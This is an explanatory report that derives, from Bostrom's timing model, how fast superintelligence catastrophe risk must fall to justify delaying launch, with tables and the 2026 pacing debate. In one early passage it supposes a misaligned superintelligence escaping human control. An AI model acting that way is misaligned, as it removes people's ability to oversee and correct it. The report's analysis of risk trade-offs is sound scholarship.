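# How fast must catastrophe risk fall to justify waiting? Break-even rates in models of when to launch superintelligence

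## The choice between launching now and waiting

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far outperforms people at almost every kind of thinking, including scientific research. No such system exists yet. It might cure most diseases and reverse ageing if it worked as its makers intended, but it might kill everyone if it didn't. Since the early 2000s, a few researchers have built formal models of when it would be best to deploy such a system, given both possibilities. In these models, waiting reduces the danger because safety research continues, but people meanwhile die of causes that a successful system might have removed. The break-even rate is how fast the danger must fall for the benefit of waiting one more year to equal the harm from those deaths. Waiting another year is better than deploying at once only if the danger falls faster than this.

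### The quantities in the models

In these models, a launch is the single moment when someone deploys superintelligence, and it leads to either success or catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) acknowledges in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that real deployment may have no such moment and may instead be a gradual series of advances, releases and uses across the economy. He models a single launch because it makes the trade-off easier to see, and he expects the reasoning to apply to more complicated cases.

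The catastrophe probability, P(t), is the chance that a launch t years from now kills everyone. This is narrower than the chance that something goes badly wrong. Bostrom notes that the tolerable chance of a misaligned system (one with goals its makers did not intend) could be higher than that of extinction, because a superintelligence could escape human control and still leave many people alive. Estimates of "AI risk" from surveys or speeches often measure something broader than P, so they can't be used in these formulas without adjustment.

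A fall in P can be measured in percentage points or as a percentage of the remaining risk. If the risk is 50% today, a fall of one percentage point brings it to 49%, while a fall of one percent of the remaining risk brings it to 49.5%. If the risk is 5%, one percentage point is a fifth of it, and the same two falls leave 4% and 4.95%. The break-even rate is measured in percentage points per year. In Bostrom's basic timing model, however, safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. This share, g, is the proportional rate of safety progress. With g at 10%, a risk of 50% falls to 45% after one year, 40.5% after two and about 36.5% after three, so the yearly fall shrinks from 5 points to about 4. Waiting can therefore be worthwhile at the start and stop being worthwhile later, even though g stays constant.

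The harm from waiting depends mostly on the mortality hazard, the yearly chance that a person dies of ordinary causes. The models use one hazard, m0, for the time before launch and a much lower one, m1, for the time after a successful launch. Bostrom sets m0 at a constant 2.5% a year, which gives an average remaining life of 40 years (one divided by the hazard). This is a simplification because deaths cluster in old age. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to less than 1% of the world's population in a year (calculated here), so a constant 2.5% overstates how many people would die during a short wait.

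Discounting means counting a benefit for less merely because it comes later. The yearly rate is the pure time discount rate, ρ. At 3%, a year of healthy life ten years from now counts for about three quarters as much as one today, and a year of healthy life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much (calculated here). This rate excludes the chance of dying before the later year arrives, because the mortality hazard already covers it.

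### Surgery and Russian roulette

Writers who oppose building superintelligence sometimes compare it to Russian roulette, and the title of a 2023 essay by Hunt and Yampolskiy calls it riskier than the game. A player with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver accepts a one-in-six chance of death that he could avoid by putting the gun down. If declining to build superintelligence were just as harmless, even a modest catastrophe risk P would be hard to defend.

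Bostrom rejects the comparison because declining leaves everyone now alive on course to die, most within a few decades and the old and gravely ill much sooner. He also points to dangers other than AI, which he expects to grow as other powerful technologies emerge. He instead compares the choice to that of a patient with advanced coronary artery disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without surgery, the patient might live several more months, with a small daily risk of a fatal heart attack that adds up over time. The operation carries a much higher immediate risk of death, but if it works, the patient gains many years in better health.

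Whether to operate now depends on how much risk the patient will accept, how heavily later years count, how much better life after surgery would be, and whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available. Even a patient who is certain to want the operation eventually may be better off waiting, and the timing models are about whether to wait.

The surgery comparison makes an early launch look more urgent than Bostrom's own numbers do. A heart patient with months to live would probably not survive a year's delay. The average person in his model has a 2.5% chance of dying in that year, so waiting for the better surgeon is far less risky. The patient also consents to an operation that risks only their own life, while a launch would risk everyone's, including the lives of people who would refuse. A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* made a similar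 objection, that the analysis lets a utilitarian planner make the patient's decision. Bostrom replied that one can analyse the trade-offs of a choice without settling who ought to make it. That is fair, but it means that the surgery comparison can inform the choice without giving anyone the authority to make it.

### The 97% figure

Bostrom begins with a simple choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without superintelligence, he supposes, people have 40 years left on average. This is the world's life expectancy at birth, roughly 73 years, minus the median age, a little over 30, then rounded. With superintelligence, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is between 0.05% and 0.08%. At 0.07% a year, the average person would live about another 1,400 years.

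Let x be the chance that an immediate launch kills everyone. Launching then gives an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years, because the years arrive only if the launch succeeds. It beats never launching when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds when x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At a risk of 50%, launching gives an average of 700 years. At 90% it gives 140, at 97% it gives 42, and at 98% it gives 28, which is worse than never launching (averages calculated here).

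The general version allows life after a launch to be better as well as longer. With quality weights q0 for a year of life before launch and q1 for a year after a successful one, launching wins when

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0).

If life afterwards is twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%, and if it is ten times as good, to 99.7%. These changes are small because the gain in lifespan, from 40 years to 1,400, already outweighs nearly everything else in the comparison. A much smaller gain in lifespan would lower the limit a lot.

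Bostrom calls the 1,400-year average conservative because superintelligence might also prevent many accidents, infections and suicides, and because he leaves out more exotic possibilities, such as copying a mind into a computer. But the average is conservative only about the possible eventual benefits of success, since it assumes that a successful launch delivers the new medicine immediately and to everyone. A slow or unequal rollout would lower it.

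The result concerns life expectancy under these assumptions and does not show that a 97% risk is acceptable. The 42-year average at that level of risk combines a 97% chance that everyone dies at once with a 3% chance that each person lives some 1,400 years. A person who prefers the ordinary 40 years to that gamble has not miscalculated. The model has no term for that preference or for future generations. Bostrom unhelpfully titles his table of these limits "Acceptable AI-risk", but he is more careful in his conclusions, where he writes that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

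### Why "now or never" leaves the timing open

The 97% figure is also no reason to think that now is the best time to launch, because it compares launching now only with never launching. Few people propose never launching, and it is a very weak alternative. The serious alternative is launching later. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban of unlimited duration, seem on Bostrom's reading to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

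Suppose the risk today is 20%. Launching now gives an average of 1,120 years and never launching gives 40, so launching now is far better. If waiting one year would cut the risk to 10%, waiting gives about 1,230 years and is better than launching now. If the risk would fall only to 19%, waiting gives about 1,107 years and is worse (calculated here from Bostrom's timing formula, without discounting). Comparing now with never gives the same answer in both cases because the comparison doesn't include how fast the risk is falling. The break-even rate is the yearly fall in risk at which waiting and launching now are equally good, which here is between one and ten percentage points.

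Waiting a single year can shorten the average life by 13 years even when the risk has fallen, because people who die during the wait lose an 80% chance of 1,400 years of life, rather than just the few decades they would otherwise have had. The larger the gain from a successful launch, the more is lost with each ordinary death before it. This is why short waits can be best in models that count only people alive today, even at risks that most people would find appalling.

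### Whose interests count

All the numbers so far come from a person-affecting view, which here counts only the interests of people who already exist. On that view, extinction is terrible because billions of people lose the rest of their lives, but those people were going to die anyway, and a long delay can deprive them of almost everything they stood to gain. An impersonal view also counts people who may or may not come to exist. Extinction is then bad mainly because it prevents that future, and the deaths of one generation during a delay matter little by comparison. The same facts can therefore support opposite choices under the two views. Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for future work. Under the forum version, he added that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, only that it may be one part of a more plausible and more complicated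 view. Several readers there rejected it as a basis for decisions about everyone's future.

In his earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom took an impersonal perspective and showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), Binder weighed the one-off danger of a launch against the background dangers that build up while people wait. The economist Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), asked how long a society should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Bostrom's paper on optimal timing and a further model by Gan were both published in 2026.

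### The debate in late 2026

The question is now a matter of company policy as well as theory. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of those companies, called for slower capability gains that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His essay opens with his belief that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

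On 30 November Amodei went further and called for a law that would make companies wait before using a much stronger model to help build its successors. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), he recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted one of 14 days and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's leaders want AI companies to agree on such limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

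These are short waits. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that a 60-to-90-day rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day version by about two weeks. Lifland, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an internationally negotiated slowdown lasting many years.

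Part of this disagreement is about how fast the danger can fall. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. He also objects to treating the risk as a roll of dice with fixed odds, since it depends on how carefully people build and govern the technology. If he is right, a year of waiting lowers P only through the safety work people do in that year. Lifland doubts that a year or two of such work, even with AI speeding up the research, would show with high confidence how to align a superintelligence.

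## The break-even rate defined and derived

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how fast the danger of a launch can fall. How much their disagreement matters depends on how fast the danger must fall to justify waiting, which can be worked out from the appendix to Bostrom's paper on optimal timing. His basic timing model has four inputs: the probability of catastrophe today, the speed at which it is falling, and the mortality hazards before launch and after a successful one. The model counts every year of life equally, regardless of when it comes or how good it is. Only his later versions add discounting and quality weights.

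### Expected years of life for each launch date

Bostrom scores a launch date by the average number of years that people alive today would go on to live. For a launch t years from now, the average is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − P(t)) / m1.

The term before the plus sign is the number of years people live before the launch. It is a little less than t because some people die during the wait. It equals 0.99 years for a one-year wait and 8.8 years for a ten-year wait.

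The part after the plus sign counts the years people live after the launch. The term e^(−m0·t) is the chance that a person is still alive at launch, which is 97.5% after one year and 78% after ten. The term 1 − P(t) is the chance that the launch succeeds, and 1/m1 is the average remaining life after a success, which is 1,400 years. A catastrophe eliminates the years after the launch but not the years people have already lived.

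With an immediate launch, t is zero and the formula reduces to (1 − P) × 1,400, the calculation that produced the 97% figure. If the launch never happens, only the first part remains, and it equals the ordinary 40 years.

### What one more year costs

Suppose again that the risk today is 20%, so that a launch is worth 1,120 years of life on average. A 2.5% chance of dying during a year's wait is an expected loss of 28 years. The person also lives through the year of waiting, so the net loss is 27 years. Each percentage point off the catastrophe probability is worth 14 years, because it adds one percentage point to the chance of living 1,400 years. The risk therefore has to fall by 27/14, or about 1.93 percentage points, for a year's wait to break even.

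Calculus gives the same answer for any level of risk. The derivative of E(t), which measures how the average changes as the launch moves later, is

E′(t) = e^(−m0·t) × [1 − m0 × (1 − P) / m1 − P′ / m1].

Here P′ is the rate at which the catastrophe probability is changing, so it is negative while the risk is falling. Waiting pays as long as the bracket is positive. Multiplying the bracket by m1 and rearranging gives the condition

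−P′ > m0 × (1 − P) − m1.

The left side is how fast the risk is falling, and the right side is the break-even rate. The main term of that rate, m0 × (1 − P), is the chance of dying during the year multiplied by the chance that the launch would have worked. The m1 at the end is a small credit for the year lived while waiting, one year out of 1,400. Bostrom sets the derivative to zero and solves directly for the best launch date instead of printing the condition in this form, so the break-even rates below are calculated here from his formula.

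The 1,400-year life expectancy after success barely affects the result. A longer life increases the loss from each death during the wait, but it increases the loss from a catastrophe in the same proportion. The result therefore depends mostly on the balance between the risk of dying before the launch and the risk of dying because of it, which Bostrom himself says drives his results.

### The rates at different levels of risk

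With m0 at 1/40 and m1 at 1/1,400, the rates are as follows (all calculated here).

| Catastrophe probability now | Break-even rate, in percentage points per year | Equivalent share of the remaining risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.40 | 91% |
| 5% | 2.30 | 37% |
| 10% | 2.18 | 20% |
| 20% | 1.93 | 9.2% |
| 50% | 1.18 | 2.3% |
| 80% | 0.43 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.06% |
| 97.1% | 0 | 0% |

In percentage points, the required fall gets smaller as the risk gets larger, because a person who dies while waiting loses less when the launch would probably have failed. At 95% risk, that person loses a 5% chance of 1,400 years, or 70 years. A 2.5% chance of dying during the year is therefore an expected loss of 1.75 years, and the year lived while waiting offsets one of them. Almost any improvement in safety makes up the remaining 0.75 years.

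The proportional figures change much more with the level of risk, because they divide the required fall by the risk itself. When the risk is 5% rather than 20%, the break-even rate in percentage points is only a fifth higher, but the risk is a quarter of the size, so the required proportional fall goes from 9% a year to 37%. In the model, 2.5% of people die in a year of waiting, so even eliminating a risk smaller than that would not make up for the deaths. Below a risk of about 2.4%, only a wait of less than a year can be worthwhile (calculated here).

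A safety programme that is equally productive at every level of risk can justify waiting at some levels but not at others. Suppose researchers can remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year. At 50% risk, that is about 5 percentage points a year, more than four times the break-even rate. At 20% it is about 2.1 points, barely enough to justify waiting, and at 5% it is about half a point, well below the break-even rate of 2.3.

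A break-even rate is how fast risk must be falling at a given moment to justify waiting. In percentage points, the figure for a full year's wait is nearly the same. At 20% risk, it is 1.95 points, compared with a break-even rate of 1.93 points a year. The proportional figure can differ more, because steady proportional progress removes fewer points as the year goes on. At 5% risk, progress of 37% a year is just enough to justify a very short wait, while a full year's wait requires about 47% (calculated here).

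### The highest tolerable risk

The break-even rate reaches zero at the 97% limit. At that level, launching now is worth as much as never launching, so waiting a year loses nothing even if safety doesn't improve.

This limit does not determine when to launch, though critics and defenders of the paper can easily think it does. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that immediate launch comes out best in some of Bostrom's cases even when the risk is 95%. Such a case does exist, but in the basic version of the model it is the one in which safety work achieves nothing. Waiting is then pointless, and launching gives an average of 70 years, compared with 40 for never launching. If safety work removes even 0.1% of the remaining risk each year, the best wait at 95% risk is 17 years.

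This doesn't resolve Haggstrom's worry. If the risk starts at 95% and progress is 1% a year, the best wait is about 31 years, and the launch that follows still has a 69% chance of killing everyone (calculated here). Few people who heard that a model favoured waiting three decades would guess that the remaining risk was so high.

### The risk bar

The 69% is an example of the risk bar, the level of P at or below which launching at once beats waiting. It comes from the same condition as the break-even rate. If safety work removes a steady share of the remaining risk, then the risk falls at a speed of r × P. Putting that on the left side of the condition and solving for P shows that waiting pays only while

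P > (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r).

The right side is the bar, which is the break-even level of risk for a given speed of progress. To find a break-even rate, one fixes the level of risk and solves for the speed instead. With progress of 10% a year, r is −ln(0.9), or 0.105, and the bar is 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6%.

The bar, meaning the level of risk at which it is best to launch, does not depend on the starting risk. Two worlds with the same rate of progress would launch at the same level of risk even if one started at 50% and the other at 95%, though the second would launch later. The bar can be high. A commenter on the forum version of Bostrom's paper worked out that with a starting risk of 50% and progress of 5% a year, it is best to launch when the risk is still 32%, which gives an average of 774 years of life. Launching at once would give 700. Waiting 30 years would cut the risk to about 11%,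 but so many people would have died by then that the average would drop to about 610 (the 11% and 610 figures are calculated here).

The bar is the point where further safety work no longer adds to average lifespan faster than deaths during the wait reduce it. It is not a level of safety in the ordinary sense. When progress is slow, the bar is high because waiting gains little, even if launching would be very dangerous.

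### The optimal delay

The best waiting time is however long the risk takes to fall to the bar:

t* = (1/r) × ln(P today / risk bar).

If the risk today is at or below the bar, the best wait is zero. With a risk of 20% falling by 10% a year, the ratio of today's risk to the bar is 0.200/0.186, or about 1.07. Its natural logarithm is 0.071, and dividing by 0.105 gives 0.67 years, or about eight months.

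Choosing between nearby launch dates makes little difference, which is easy to miss when the answer looks this exact. The figures below, calculated for this report, are for the same case at several launch dates.

| Wait | Risk at launch | Share of people still alive at launch | Average years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 100% | 1,120.0 |
| 8 months | 18.6% | 98.3% | 1,120.8 |
| 1 year | 18.0% | 97.5% | 1,120.6 |
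| 2 years | 16.2% | 95.1% | 1,117.9 |
| 5 years | 11.8% | 88.2% | 1,094.3 |
| 10 years | 7.0% | 77.9% | 1,023.1 |
| 20 years | 2.4% | 60.7% | 844.2 |

The optimal wait of eight months adds less than one year to an average lifespan of 1,120 years. Waiting five years lowers the average by about 26 years, or 2%, and cuts the chance that everyone dies from 20% to 12%. Someone who puts even a modest value on anything besides average lifespan could reasonably prefer the longer wait. This is a good reason to follow Bostrom's advice not to fixate on the specific numbers. The break-even rate is more informative here, because it shows that progress of 10% a year is very close to the 9.2% at which launching and waiting a little are equally good.

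If safety progress is steady, comparing its current speed with the break-even rate is enough to decide whether to wait at all. Once the risk is below the threshold for waiting, it stays below, so if waiting another year isn't worthwhile now, it won't be later. This comparison is not enough if safety progress will speed up.

### Why fast and slow progress both lead to short waits

Bostrom calculates the best wait for seven starting risks and seven rates of progress. The table below gives his results, with one correction, and adds the risk bar calculated here for each rate. "Now" means launching as soon as possible is best.

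| Share of risk removed per year | Risk bar | 1% risk today | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.1% | Now | Now | Now | Now | Now | Now | Never |
| 0.1% | 93.4% | Now | Now | Now | Now | Now | 16.9 years | 58.1 years |
| 1% | 69.3% | Now | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years (corrected) | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | Now | Now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years | 15.9 years |
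| 50% | 3.4% | Now | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | Now | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 1.7 months | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

The corrected cell is for a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year. Bostrom lists a wait of 14.3 years there, but his formula gives 31.4, as a commenter on the forum version found when he recomputed the table. The 14.3 is almost certainly a copy of the cell to its left. For the same rate of progress, a higher starting risk should always mean a longer wait, and the 14.3 breaks that pattern. All the other waiting times fit the formula.

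The break-even rates correctly predict where waiting becomes better than launching at once as you read down a column. At a starting risk of 50%, for example, the break-even rate is 2.3% of the remaining risk a year, so launching at once is best with progress of 1% a year and waiting is best with 10%. At a starting risk of 1%, the break-even rate is 91%, so even progress of 90% a year is slightly too slow to justify waiting.

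Slow progress leads to an early launch because each year of waiting reduces the risk so little. If the risk is 50% and safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, the risk falls by half a percentage point in the first year, less than that year's break-even rate of 1.2 points. Later falls are smaller still, so waiting another year is never justified, even though several decades of such work would remove a good part of the danger.

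Fast progress also leads to an early launch, because it soon makes the risk small. If safety work removes 90% of the remaining risk each year, a risk of 99% falls to 9.9% after one year and about 1% after two. Waiting longer could then reduce the risk by at most about 1 percentage point, while people would still be dying at a rate of 2.5% a year.

Between these extremes, the best wait can first lengthen and then shorten as progress gets faster. Starting from a risk of 20%, the best wait is zero with progress of 1% a year, eight months with 10%, two and a half years with 50% and a little over one year with 90%. By this reckoning, a government that expected its safety researchers to make progress of 10% a year, but found they were making 50%, should postpone the launch until the risk falls to 3.4%, rather than launch at 18.6% as it had planned.

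A long wait is justified only when the starting risk is high and progress is slow, so that the risk has far to fall before it reaches the bar and takes a long time to get there. If progress is too slow, however, the bar rises above the starting risk and no wait is justified. Each starting risk therefore has a longest wait that any steady rate of progress can justify. It is about 9 months for a risk of 5%, 3.3 years for 20%, 9.6 years for 50%, 20 years for 80% and 32 years for 95% (calculated here).

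These ceilings are more useful than most cells in the table because they hold for any rate of progress, so long as it is steady. On this model's assumptions, someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 20% can't justify a ten-year wait by arguing that safety research is quicker, or slower, than others believe. They would have to reject one of the assumptions, such as the mortality hazards, the steady progress or the premise that only the lifespans of people now alive matter. Someone who puts the risk at 95% can justify a three-decade wait without rejecting any.

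### Whether the wait would ever end

A commenter on the forum version of Bostrom's paper suspected that the model leads to an infinite regress. Suppose the best wait today is three years. The model counts only people who are alive when it is run, and the people alive a year from now will again have 40 years left on average. Rerunning it then would again give three years, as it would every year after that, so the launch would never come.

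The best wait gets shorter each time the model is rerun, because the catastrophe probability is an input and it is lower at each rerun. The objection is right that the population looks the same each year, since the model uses constant hazards and new people replace those who die. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The best wait is 9.4 years at first, 8.4 years a year later, when the risk is 45%, and 7.4 years a year after that, when the risk is 40.5%. After nine years the risk is 19.4% and the best wait is four and a half months (calculated here). The wait shortens by exactly one year each year because the risk level at which launching becomes the best choice depends on the hazards and the rate of progress, not on the date. Later reruns include people who weren't yet born at the first one, but this doesn't change the result because they face the same hazards as everyone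 else.

The regress would be real if the risk stopped falling while people went on expecting it to fall. Suppose the risk stays at 50%, but every year the planners forecast progress of 10% a year. Each time they run the model, they will calculate a wait of 9.4 years, and 2.5% of the population will die each year for nothing. The same would happen if new discoveries about the danger raised the estimate of P each year by as much as safety work lowered it. In the first case, the planners could stop postponing the launch by replacing their forecast with the progress they had observed, which was none. At 50% risk with no progress, launching at once is optimal in the model, even though the launch would be no safer than when the wait began.

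Bostrom describes two other ways a delay could go on indefinitely. One is hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to discount the immediate future far more steeply than the distant future. His example is a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps balking at the edge. A constant discount rate would have to be around 50% a minute to explain this behavior. Decision-makers with the same tendency could sincerely plan to launch in three years, prefer to wait when the day arrived, and set a new date.

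The other does not require this inconsistency. If the people who control the launch always come from a group that is neither very old nor very sick, each cohort may have its own good reasons to wait for decades, and by the end of those decades a new cohort may have replaced it.

The break-even formula can show how unusual such a group would have to be. Healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries already have a mortality hazard of about m1, so a successful launch would not lower their current chance of dying. Replacing m0 with m1 puts their break-even rate slightly below zero, so waiting another year benefits them as long as any catastrophe risk remains. They would still want a launch before they grew old. But if a new group of 20-year-olds made the decision every year, considering only their own lifespans, no group would ever launch. A group with a constant hazard of 1% a year would eventually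 stop waiting. If the risk fell by 10% of its current level each year, this group would launch once the risk reached its bar of 8%, which would take about 17 years from a starting risk of 50% (calculated here).

Bostrom expects competition between developers to prevent endless postponement in most circumstances. He worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over the launch date.

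## Mortality, lifespan, discounting and quality of life

The break-even rates so far assume that success raises the average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400, that every year of life counts equally, and that 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting. In the appendices to his paper, Bostrom extends the basic timing model with a pure time discount rate, ρ, and quality weights for life before and after launch. Differentiating the extended formula in the same way as before (calculated here) shows that waiting pays when the risk is falling faster than

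(m0 + ρ) × (1 − P) − (q0/q1) × (m1 + ρ).

Without discounting and with equal quality weights, this is the break-even rate derived earlier. Discounting increases the value lost by postponing a launch that might succeed, because the benefits arrive a year later and so count for less. It also increases the value credited to the year lived while waiting, but a better life after launch reduces that value.

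### How much longer people would live

Bostrom also considers a much smaller medical benefit, where success raises the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, as might happen if ageing proved hard to treat. Launching now then beats never launching only if the risk of catastrophe is below 33.3%, compared with 97% in the main case. The limit rises to 66.7% if life after launch is also twice as good, and to 93.3% if it is ten times as good.

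The break-even rate falls even more sharply, from 1.93 percentage points a year to 0.33 at a risk of 20%. With safety progress of 10% a year and the same starting risk, the best wait grows from eight months to about 11 years (calculated here). The table gives break-even rates at 20% risk for other lifespans, without discounting (all calculated here).

| Average remaining life after success | Life equally good | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
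|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years (no gain) | −0.50 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 60 years | 0.33 | 1.17 | 1.83 |
| 100 years | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.90 |
| 200 years | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.95 |
| 1,400 years | 1.93 | 1.96 | 1.99 |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Nearly all the effect of a longer average lifespan after launch comes from raising it from 40 years to 200, and raising it from 1,400 years to infinity has almost no effect. Several readers of the forum version objected that the 1,400 was arbitrary, and one argued that a lifespan of a million or a billion years would make immediate launch best in all but extreme cases. Bostrom replied that he had picked the number "somewhat arbitrarily", and that longer lifespans would not have this result in his later models, which include discounting. They do not have it in the basic model either. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, the best wait is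 9.4 years if people live for 1,400 years on average after launch, and 9.1 years if they never die (calculated here).

The case for haste therefore requires a large gain in either lifespan or quality of life, though lifespans could be far shorter than 1,400 years. If success brought neither gain, the break-even rate at 20% risk would be negative, and there would be no reason to hurry.

Another commenter asked why we should expect everyone to get the treatment, given the obstacles of price, politics and national exclusion, and imagined that only 3,000 billionaires did. The average remaining life would then barely rise above 40 years, but it would rise quickly as access widened. If 0.7% of people gained 1,400 years and everyone else gained nothing, the break-even rate at 20% risk would be about zero. It would be 1 point if 4.4% of people gained, and 1.4 points if 10% did (calculated here).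 The arithmetic is the same if everyone has a 10% chance that the treatment works at all. In both cases a few enormous gains outweigh many ordinary lifespans, which is a reason to distrust averages here. The value of extra years may also diminish as they accumulate.

A lag between the launch and the treatment hardly changes the break-even rate, because postponing the launch by a year still postpones the treatment by a year. A comment under the forum essay *The Costs of Caution* gives an example of such a lag, in which AI able to do human research arrives in 2035 and, after years of trials and manufacturing, a cure for cancer follows in 2040 instead of 2200. The lag lowers the average lifespan, because people die before the treatment reaches them. With a ten-year lag, the break-even rate at 20% risk is 1.91 points instead of 1.93 (calculated here).

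There are two exceptions. If people could do some of the slow work before the launch, such as building factories or setting up trials, a year of waiting would postpone the treatment by less than a year. The second is discounting, which makes a distant treatment worth much less.

### Discounting and the quality of life after launch

Discounting reduces the value of a very long life. At 3% a year, an average of 1,400 more years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and an average of 40 more years is worth about 18. Success therefore makes the rest of a person's life 1.8 times as valuable, compared with 35 times without discounting (calculated here). Because the extra years add so little value, the quality of life after launch matters a great deal. These are the break-even rates at 20% risk, with no discounting and at Bostrom's three discount rates (all calculated here).

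| Discount rate | Life equally good | Twice as good | Ten times as good | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.93 | 1.96 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| 1.5% | 1.63 | 2.41 | 3.04 | 3.20 |
| 3% | 1.33 | 2.86 | 4.09 | 4.40 |
| 5% | 0.93 | 3.46 | 5.49 | 6.00 |

Discounting lowers the rate in the first column and raises it in the others. Suppose someone is so impatient that only the coming year matters to them. Waiting gives them a year of ordinary life for certain, while launching gives them an 80% chance of a year of life after launch. If the two years are equally good, launching only adds risk, so they wait. If the year after launch would be twice as good, launching is worth 1.6 ordinary years on average and waiting is worth one, so they launch.

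Bostrom describes this reversal and says that it depends on how much better life becomes. It also depends on the risk, since discounting favours haste when q1/q0 is greater than 1/(1 − P), which is 1.25 at a risk of 20%, 2 at 50% and 5 at 80% (calculated here). In his results for life twice as good, with a starting risk of 80% and progress of 0.1% a year, the risk stays high for so long that heavier discounting lengthens the best wait, from 20 years at a discount rate of 1.5% to 122 years at 3% and 203 years at 5%. With progress of 10% a year, the launch comes at a much lower risk, and heavier discounting shortens the wait slightly, from 12.2 years to 11.1 and 10.1 at the same three discount rates.

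The quality effect levels off, as the lifespan effect does, because a better life after launch increases the loss from a catastrophe as well as the loss from delay. Once the year lived while waiting has little value by comparison, further improvement multiplies both losses by the same factor. At 20% risk and 3% discounting, the break-even rate rises from 1.3 to 4.1 points as the quality ratio goes from one to ten, but no ratio can raise it above 4.4.

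The risk bar has the same kind of ceiling. In the extended model, waiting pays only while

P > [(m0 + ρ) − (q0/q1) × (m1 + ρ)] / (m0 + ρ + r).

With 3% discounting and risk falling by 10% a year, launching at once is justified only if the starting risk is below 15% when life after launch is as good as before, 25% when it is twice as good, and 32% when it is ten times as good. This threshold can't go above 34% however good life becomes (calculated here), so at a starting risk of 50%, no improvement in quality of life would justify launching at once.

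The next table gives the best waits Bostrom reports at 3% discounting if life after launch is either as good as life now or twice as good.

| Share of risk removed per year | 20% risk, equally good | 20% risk, twice as good | 50% risk, equally good | 50% risk, twice as good | 80% risk, equally good | 80% risk, twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Now | Now | Never | Now | Never | Never |
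| 0.1% | Now | Now | 142 years | Now | 612 years | 122 years |
| 1% | Now | Now | 29 years | Now | 76 years | 27 years |
| 10% | 2.6 years | Now | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 4.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |

"Never" appears where the break-even rate is negative and the risk is not falling. With 3% discounting and equal quality, the break-even rate reaches zero at a risk of 44%, compared with 97% without discounting. In the discounted case, launching now at a risk above 44% is worth less than never launching, so waiting is better even if safety work does not reduce the risk. At a risk of 50%, the break-even rate is −0.3, so another year of waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk rises by less than 0.3 points (calculated here).

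With any safety progress, the risk eventually falls low enough to justify launching, but some of the resulting waits are so long that they effectively mean "never". After 142 years, nobody whose interests the model counts would still be alive. The formula gives a launch date only because, with a constant hazard of 2.5%, about 3% of the present population would survive that long. Bostrom concludes that discounting "rarely produces very long delays" unless the rate is quite high. That holds when safety progress is 10% a year or faster. But when progress is 1% a year or slower and the risk is high, his medium discount rate of 3% is enough to produce waits of decades or centuries.

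### How many people die during a short wait

The constant mortality hazard affects short waits more than any choice of discount rate does at equal quality of life. Bostrom cites 170,000 deaths a day, which is 0.76% of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people per year (calculated here). The constant hazard of 2.5% per year therefore implies more than three times as many deaths in the first year of waiting as actually occur.

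People can have an average of 40 years left to live without 2.5% of them dying each year. Suppose everyone dies at 80 and the population is spread evenly across ages 0 to 80. The average person has 40 years left, but only the 79-year-olds die in the coming year, and they are one eightieth of the population, or 1.25%. The real population is younger, with a median age of a little over 30, so the share who die each year is even lower.

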